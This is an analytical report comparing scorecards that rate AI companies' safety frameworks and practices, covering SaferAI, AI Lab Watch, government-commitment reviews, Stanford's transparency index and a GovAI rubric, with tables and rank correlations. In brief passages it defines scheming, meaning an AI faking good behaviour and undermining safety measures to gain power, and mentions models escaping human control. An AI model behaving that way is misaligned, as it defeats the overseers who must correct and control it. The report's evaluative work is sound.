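In the later study of twelve frameworks, Meta's score for this branch fell ten points to 23%. Its mark for publishing risk models fell from 90% to 50%, and its mark for defining a method fell from 75% to 50%. The change probably came from the marking, because Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. The researchers had also merged the five criteria on unknown risks into two, and the sheet doesn't include the scorer's name. They describe their method as fixed over time, but the drop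 suggests that readers should be careful about comparing editions.

### Results for twelve frameworks

The study, last revised in March 2026, scores twelve companies.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
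| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead of the rest, but their order could easily have been reversed. Anthropic gets 75% for having an oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while OpenAI gets zero. That criterion adds 1.9 points to Anthropic's score, which is more than its lead over OpenAI. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, comes third. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind, although other raters put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

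Almost every company neglects unknown risks. Eight of the twelve score zero for processes to discover them, and the others score 10%. OpenAI once promised a dedicated team to find new categories of risk, but dropped the promise from later versions of its framework. The companies mostly track two to four familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is worrying because AI systems don't gain new abilities in predictable ways.

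No company states a full risk tolerance. xAI comes fairly close, with a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so a company could adopt either definition whether it would accept a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-ten chance.

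Within risk treatment, the companies score lowest on planning for models that escape human control. The median for these protections is 6%, because the companies mostly describe research they hope to do. Their security scores vary much more. Amazon gets 74% for nearly three pages on topics such as encryption standards, while xAI gets zero because it asserts that its security is appropriate without describing it. xAI's security may be excellent, but its framework doesn't include enough detail to judge.

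SaferAI also gives every company 10% or less for numerical limits on how often safeguards may fail, and xAI gets zero. The zero seems harsh, since xAI's framework requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. SaferAI could reply that it wants a limit tied to each level of dangerous ability, and xAI's limit isn't. Even a mark of 50% would have added less than half a point to xAI's overall score.

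### The peer ceiling

To estimate how much the companies could improve just by copying each other, Stelling and colleagues imagine a developer that matches the best company on every criterion. Its score, which they call the *peer ceiling*, would be 51%, almost three times the median.

| Component | Median | Published peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
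| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The researchers suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies don't use them, while good practices for risk analysis may still need to be developed.

The researchers' 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks like a mistake, however, because it is the score of the best single company, OpenAI. In the full results, the highest marks combine to 23% for setting a risk tolerance (weighted 35%) and 48% for turning it into thresholds (weighted 65%), which gives a weighted average of 39%. Using 39% raises the overall ceiling to about 54%, close to the 53% that SaferAI's website gave earlier, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling, but the gap between the ceiling and the median doubles from 11 points to 22, so companies could improve their risk analysis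 considerably by copying each other.

The ceiling shows that at least one company was willing to make each promise, but not that any single company could keep them all. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers consider closest to the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Those five may have something to learn from smaller rivals, or companies with weaker models may find it easy to make strict promises about dangerous abilities because they don't expect to have to keep them soon. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

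### Governance results

In banks and other high-risk businesses, the people who take risks are usually separate from the people who challenge them, and internal auditors check both. SaferAI looks for the same separation at AI companies.

| Arrangement | Highest mark | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | None above 25% |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, the rest 10% or less |
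| Committee that advises management on risk | OpenAI, 90% | None above 25% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% or 75% | Seven at zero |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%, the rest zero |

The median mark for having an executive risk officer is zero. SaferAI wants this officer to make sure that risk management works but not to own the risks, so that the officer stays independent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the company follows its policy, but also approves decisions to train or deploy models and makes the final decision together with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues note that the officer's role is unclear, and the 75% they give Anthropic seems generous because the officer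 may be checking their own decisions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. SaferAI gives OpenAI 50% for having people who can challenge management, because the company's leaders can decide without the group. That score ties for the highest, and seven companies get 10% or less.

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and usually report to someone other than the managers in charge of those controls. SaferAI gives OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere zero for using internal auditors on AI risk. Several of these are large listed companies that presumably have internal auditors, but their frameworks don't give the auditors a role. Microsoft mentions independent internal audit, though it is unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had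 followed procedure.

The study reports these marks inconsistently. Microsoft has 50% for internal audit in the discussion and 75% in the full results, and G42 has 10%, 25% or 50% depending on the passage. The largest of these differences changes the overall score by one point. OpenAI's score for governance as a whole is 35% in one table and 39% in another. The errors are too small to affect the main findings, but they could change the order of companies a point or two apart.

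External audits are more common. G42 promises one every year to check compliance with its framework. Anthropic promises a review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had completed every required report without judging whether the reports were right.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Anthropic's board receives reports on dangerous abilities and safeguards but has no designated risk committee. At most of the other companies, the chief executive has wide discretion over whether to proceed.

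For each arrangement in the table, at least one company scores 50% or more, but Anthropic, the highest-rated company overall, scores only 49% for governance. OpenAI has a strong board committee but no risk officer, while Anthropic has a risk officer but no strong board committee.

### From all public documents to frameworks alone

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, graded six companies from 0 to 5 on everything they had made public. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate", according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was grading frameworks on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%. Anthropic then scored 35%, and Meta had risen from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's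 *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Anthropic's 2.2 was equivalent to 44%, but much of the drop to 35% could be due to the change in what SaferAI graded.

SaferAI wanted to grade standing commitments, so it gives Anthropic no credit for open-ended adversarial testing that the company described in a 2022 research paper but not in its framework. It also made the change for two practical reasons. Large companies publish far more than small ones, so counting everything published favours them. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

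The narrower scope makes the ratings easier to check, since a reader can compare each mark with a short public document. It also reduces the advantage of having a large communications department. But SaferAI can no longer give credit for good work that a company leaves out of its framework, and it gives full credit for promises that a company doesn't keep. For example, xAI gets 75% for its commitments to protect employees who speak up, while the Future of Life Institute's staff gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1 out of 10.

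Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get high marks for setting a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. They defend the approach by arguing that companies should make these commitments publicly, so a poor framework is itself a failing.

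This argument is strongest where the law relies on frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer trying to reduce the risk of fines would change "will" to "may", and SaferAI would lower the company's score for that edit.

The change of scope also removed companies that had not published a framework. SaferAI labelled Mistral "very weak" in 2024, but Mistral now has no score because it is one of six companies that pledged in Seoul to publish a framework and hadn't done so by the time of the study. Cohere published one and came last with 8%. Because the ranking omits companies that published nothing, last place doesn't show that Cohere is the worst company in the industry.

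### Is the benchmark too demanding?

The obvious objection to these scores is that SaferAI is asking for methods that don't exist, and that a score of 18% mostly reflects this. AI companies are young, and their technology is unlike a reactor or an aeroplane. Nuclear power and aviation developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and their engineers can often estimate how likely a component is to fail. Nobody can yet estimate the chance that a language model will help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes through risk management stage by stage and identifies unsolved problems specific to frontier AI.

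Stelling and colleagues largely accept the premise, calling the benchmark aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They reply that regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries, so measuring how far short they fall is useful. They add that AI companies may have less room to learn from accidents, because some possible accidents would be global or irreversible. The peer ceiling provides a second, easier standard for readers who find the main one unrealistic.

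The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where SaferAI asks for probabilities that nobody can estimate well. It is much weaker for governance, because a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, set up a board committee or tell its internal auditors to examine AI.

Leaving out risk analysis and averaging the other three components raises Anthropic's score from 34% to 39% and the median from 18% to 19%. Most of the shortfall therefore lies outside risk analysis, the component that depends most on science that does not yet exist, although parts of the others, such as controlling a deceptive model, also depend on such science.

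A strict benchmark also doesn't distort comparisons between companies unless it is unfair to some more than others. The bigger worry may be that SaferAI's benchmark is becoming dated. Campos (2025) said in *The EU Code of Practice* that the European code had since "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework. A company that has signed the code has already agreed to many similar requirements, so it has little basis for objecting that they come from the wrong industry.

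### When companies rewrite their frameworks

Because SaferAI keeps a quotation for each mark, it can show what a company changed when its score moves. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained these changes. Both may have kept the same practices internally, but outsiders now have less to hold them to.

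The most important revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026, too late for the study. SaferAI scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In Version 3.0, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause and added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The company has kept revising the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

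Anthropic scored 50% on the pause criterion, which has a published weight of 3.25% of the total. Scoring zero there because of the lost commitment would lower its overall score by 1.6 points and, if nothing else changed, put it slightly behind OpenAI. Losing every mark it had for thresholds, safeguard requirements and pausing combined would lower its overall score by less than five points and still leave it well ahead of G42.

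The new rules for external review could also restore some of those points. If SaferAI raised Anthropic's marks from 10% to 75% for outside vetting of its capability tests, from 25% to 75% for outside vetting of how it monitors safeguards, and from 75% to 90% for external audit, the combined gain would be 1.6 points, which would cancel the loss. Under SaferAI's weights, a company can therefore give up its promise to stop and keep the same score by accepting more outside review.

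## AI Lab Watch and narrower scorecards

AI Lab Watch is based on one person's judgment of which actions by AI companies would do most to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, redid the content from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining the site that September. Other scorecards cover narrower topics, such as whether a company has kept its promises to the White House or how much it discloses about its training data.

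### Seven categories and one total

On 13 July 2025, AI Lab Watch showed these scores:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
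| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Most of the categories are about preparing for models more dangerous than those of 2025. *Scheming* is when an AI system fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare to catch such a system, especially while they are using it internally. His security standard is that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company should be able to protect its model weights from the world's most capable hacking organisations, even if those organisations make the theft a top priority.

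Anthropic's total is the weighted sum of its category scores:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.47

Anthropic gets 11.9 points for risk assessment and 9.5 for safety research, which together make up more than three quarters of its score. Scheming and extreme security account for a third of the total weight, but Anthropic gets only one point for the two combined. No company scored above 8% in either category, which suggests that the industry had hardly begun to prepare for AI that schemes or for theft by the most capable attackers.

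The order of the top three doesn't depend much on his weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The order of Meta and xAI depends entirely on the weights. Each got 28% in one category, 1% in risk assessment, 2% in scheming and zero in the rest. Meta came out ahead because its 28% was in safety research, weighted at 14%, while xAI's was in information sharing, weighted at 8%.

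Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important it currently was for safety and by how much its criteria could reveal. A low weight could mean that he thought the category mattered little, or that it mattered a lot but was hard to judge from outside, so a reader who disagrees with the weight can't tell which judgment to dispute.

Most of AI Lab Watch's criteria assess what companies do, and its information-sharing category assesses what they disclose. Some criteria in the original version also gave credit for commitments, and one critic objected that it awarded too many points for promises that companies could easily break.

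The last version of the site showed small changes in the five heaviest categories:

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
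| Preparation for extreme security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the weights and the other two categories stayed as they were in July, Anthropic finished with about 28%, Google DeepMind with 20%, OpenAI with 18%, Meta with 5 or 6%, xAI with 4%, Microsoft with 3% and DeepSeek with 1 or 2%. Stein-Perlman then added a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return to it or hand it over. The scores are more than a year old and describe how companies behaved in 2025.

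### Doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman was never very confident in his scores. The site carried a warning that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, then, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information, that they were much better than any existing substitute, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. Habryka, who worked on the site's design, added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

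Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score of 100% would presumably mean that a company does everything on Stein-Perlman's list, but 37% has no such clear meaning. A company with perfect marks for risk assessment and safety research and nothing else would get 41%, far above Anthropic, even though anyone might be able to steal or misuse its models. The total shows that Anthropic was doing much more than Microsoft on Stein-Perlman's list, but not whether either company was doing enough.

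The first version also drew a more specific complaint, that it penalised companies for releasing their model weights. One criterion in its deployment section called for companies to keep their most powerful models private or offer them only through an interface they control. Failing that, a company could name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. A company with an excellent policy on when to release weights could therefore meet this criterion, but it would still lose points on the others. Those covered safeguards such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't enforce once anyone can download the model.

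The critic thought that releasing weights was not clearly bad in 2024, and noted that Meta already held back some image and video models because of deepfakes. A second commenter, who had given feedback on the project before launch, at first thought the complaint was wrong but changed his mind after rereading the criteria. He proposed giving credit to a company that had a credible plan to add the safeguards once its models became dangerous. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed but didn't think fixing them would change any company's score at the time. One drawback of the proposal is that a company could earn points by describing what it would do. The second commenter would not accept that for security, where he wanted companies to demonstrate that their protections worked.

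The 2025 version handles this better. Under misuse prevention, it asks companies to *prepare* to prevent catastrophic misuse of models offered through an interface, once those models can enable it. A company that releases the weights of a fairly harmless model doesn't obviously fail that test.

Security was harder to fix. A commenter on the launch post wrote that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has had much more practice. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. The Future of Life Institute later gave up on scoring this kind of investment for a similar reason. The same commenter wanted OpenAI to get credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered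 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and might be very little by 2027. He seems right, and a rater who recorded only "20% of compute" would have greatly overstated the commitment.

Stein-Perlman had wanted the site to attract public attention, but he realised before the launch that it wouldn't. He predicted that someone else would soon produce a scorecard better suited to that, with a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts as scorers, and less focus on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute published its first index seven months later. Stein-Perlman turned to other work, including a companion site about the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities. He described that site in AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard* as more or less the only analysis of its kind. On AI Lab Watch, he linked to an article arguing that companies'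 reports on these tests mostly don't support their claims. If that is right, a scorecard that gives full credit for running a test is too generous.

### Scoring companies against what governments asked for

Stein-Perlman chose his own criteria, but several other raters have taken theirs from a government. Companies will find those criteria harder to dismiss as one person's preoccupation, particularly if they have publicly agreed to them.

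The UK government published one such list, of 42 practices that frontier AI companies should follow, on 27 October 2023, a few days before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), a review for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared the policies with the list. Stein-Perlman was a co-author.

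A group of 15 researchers gave each policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it maybe met and zero for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. The maximum was 84 points. They gave an A for 90% or more and moved down a letter every ten percentage points, with an F below 50%.

| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data audits |
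| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | No published scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Little on sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Securing weights, preventing misuse |

These differences are smaller than they look. OpenAI was one point out of 84 behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and two more points would have raised Meta to an E. Anthropic lost marks mainly because it didn't describe how it checks its training data. It seems to have thought the government's questions about auditing data were only about users' data, and it may well have had good practices that it didn't mention.

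The review scores commitment and disclosure together, because the researchers marked policies rather than checking what companies did. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, which the researchers suggested the government had probably worded too loosely. No company had shown that it was prepared for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. The second result is more informative, because a company with such a plan would have had good reason to mention it.

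The White House had secured its own voluntary commitments a few months earlier. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies followed through. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using evidence up to the end of 2024.

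The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, worded as closely as possible to the original text. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four questions, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored one on a question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks.

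| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Adobe's score of 37% is probably a mistake. The averages for all companies and for the September signatories both match the published figures if Adobe scored 50%, but are too low if it scored 37%.

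Wang and colleagues set out to measure companies' practices but came closer to measuring what companies disclose about them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. They defend the method by pointing out that companies made the promises publicly and say they support transparency. That is a fair reason to criticise a company that publishes nothing, but it doesn't show that the company broke its promises.

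The companies scored lowest on security for model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, satisfied two questions out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had satisfied two questions, the average would be only 20.8%. Some companies probably have good security that they don't describe because doing so could help an attacker. But each question was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could presumably have disclosed something without much danger.

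Watermarking, meaning hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, is at the other extreme, with an average score of 92%. Many companies earned full marks because they don't make models that produce audio or images and had nothing to watermark. The four watermarking questions are worth 13% of the total, so a company that makes no such models and has done nothing about the other seven commitments would score 13%, the same as Apple. But companies that mostly don't develop models got zero for failing to describe how they protect model weights. The scoring therefore counts an irrelevant commitment as met for watermarking and unmet for model weights, which affects the smaller companies much more than OpenAI or Google.

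Vague promises also made scoring difficult. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between guessing and perfect agreement, even though the questions allowed only two answers. The whole team discussed and settled the 117 disagreements.

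They also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this broad mean much, and recommend that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

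Other researchers have taken their criteria from official guidance. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment in which Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke of UC Berkeley judged companies against the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. UC Berkeley followed it with another risk management assessment in April 2026.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website from October 2026, grades OpenAI against a single agreement, the memorandum it signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The memorandum kept OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in control of the new for-profit company. The foundation had a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. The site's verdict on board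 governance is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent.

This verdict scores practice against a commitment that was precise enough for any outsider to check the first half of the verdict. The second half is a matter of opinion, and the site's view is that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits.

### Stanford's index of transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores companies almost entirely on disclosure. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns points by making the relevant information public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which covers 13 companies.

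Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and water. Another 30 concern the model itself, including the developer's tests for risks and the model's safeguards, and 36 concern how people use the model and how the company monitors that use. Only 11 indicators cover risks, safeguards built into the model and risk thresholds. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used for training as for disclosing its risk thresholds.

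IBM came first with 95, ten points more than the previous year's best score. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, were the only others well above average. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI came last, averaging 15. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI rates any of the top three. IBM's 95 is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

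Five companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public rankings could prevent the worst secrecy without ever making these companies really open.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Both changes were largely due to changes in method, so they are weak evidence that companies became more open and then less open. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and much of the rise came from information that companies disclosed for the first time, on an average of about 17 indicators each.

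In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several of them stricter, so that a company had to publish something useful to earn the point. A company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers gathered the evidence on six companies themselves, including Anthropic, which had submitted its own report the year before. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

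Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it came third. A harder test alone wouldn't explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, about half its previous score, while Amazon lost only two under the same new indicators.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. This matters for every rating that gives credit for safety tests, because a model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Companies reported many tests for risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

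### A rubric that nobody has filled in

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators for grading safety frameworks. They did not grade any real frameworks, and their only worked example uses five made-up ones.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks |
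|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| | Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| | Compliance | Is the company likely to meet them? |
| | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
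| | External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and audit how the company applies it? |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. A C means there is notable room for improvement and the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. Effectiveness concerns commitments, assurance mostly concerns disclosure, and adherence concerns practice, including future practice, but the rubric doesn't score outcomes.

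Alaga and colleagues' rubric differs most from SaferAI's ratings on credibility. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. Alaga and colleagues want a causal explanation of how the framework would reduce risk, with evidence from experiments or case studies, and they treat expert opinion as a weaker substitute. They don't assume that current best practice is good enough, so a company could match its best competitors in everything and still get an F. They suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

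Such a framework would do badly on feasibility, though, because nobody knows how to do the verification. The two criteria often conflict, since a company can easily keep its promises if it promises little but may be unable to if it promises enough. Grading them separately makes the conflict visible, which is a good reason not to average the seven grades. Alaga and colleagues also prefer separate grades, because a single score would lose important nuance, but they admit that the rubric gives every criterion the same importance when some surely matter more.

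They suggest three ways of producing the grades. A survey takes the fewest resources. Independent experts, ideally more than twenty, grade each criterion and explain their reasons. If half of them give a framework a B for compliance and half give it a D, the average is a C, which nobody chose. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how much the grades vary, along with the reasons. The Future of Life Institute's panel is essentially a survey of this kind with seven reviewers, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

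In a *Delphi study*, the experts begin with the same survey. They then see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their grades afterwards. In the example above, the discussion might reveal that the experts who gave a D had noticed that nobody at the company was responsible for monitoring compliance. The others could then correct their grades or explain why it didn't matter. However, people may defer to the most prominent expert instead of following the best argument. Workshops also take time to arrange, and busy experts may decline.

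The third way is an audit, in which the graders see confidential information. This seems to be the only reliable way to grade much of the rubric. A survey respondent can read a framework and judge whether its commitments are clear, but can't find out whether the safety team has enough staff, whether the product team can overrule it, or whether managers reward people for following the rules. Unless the company gives graders access, its grades for compliance and empowerment are largely guesses about how it works inside.

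## How far the ratings disagree, and why

Raters who have to guess at a company's internal practices will sometimes reach different conclusions. In the summer of 2025, three ratings covered the same five companies within about a month of one another, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of rater matters.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | AI Lab Watch | Rank |
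|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 36% | 1 | 27% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 34% | 2 | 17% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 22% | 4 | 21% | 2 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 26% | 3 | 5% | 4 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 19% | 5 | 3% | 5 |

The SaferAI scores are from 24 June, when the institute copied them for its reviewers. MLex reported slightly lower scores in mid-July, but the ranking was the same.

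The raters agreed on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. They all put Anthropic ahead of the other four, OpenAI ahead of Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind ahead of xAI. On each of the remaining three pairs, one rater disagreed with the rest. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, Stein-Perlman put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI on his site, and the institute put xAI ahead of Meta.

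### Rank correlations

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version takes the difference *d* between a company's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares for all *n* companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With five companies this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/20.

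| *d*² for each company | Institute and SaferAI | Institute and AI Lab Watch | SaferAI and AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| **ρ** | **0.7** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

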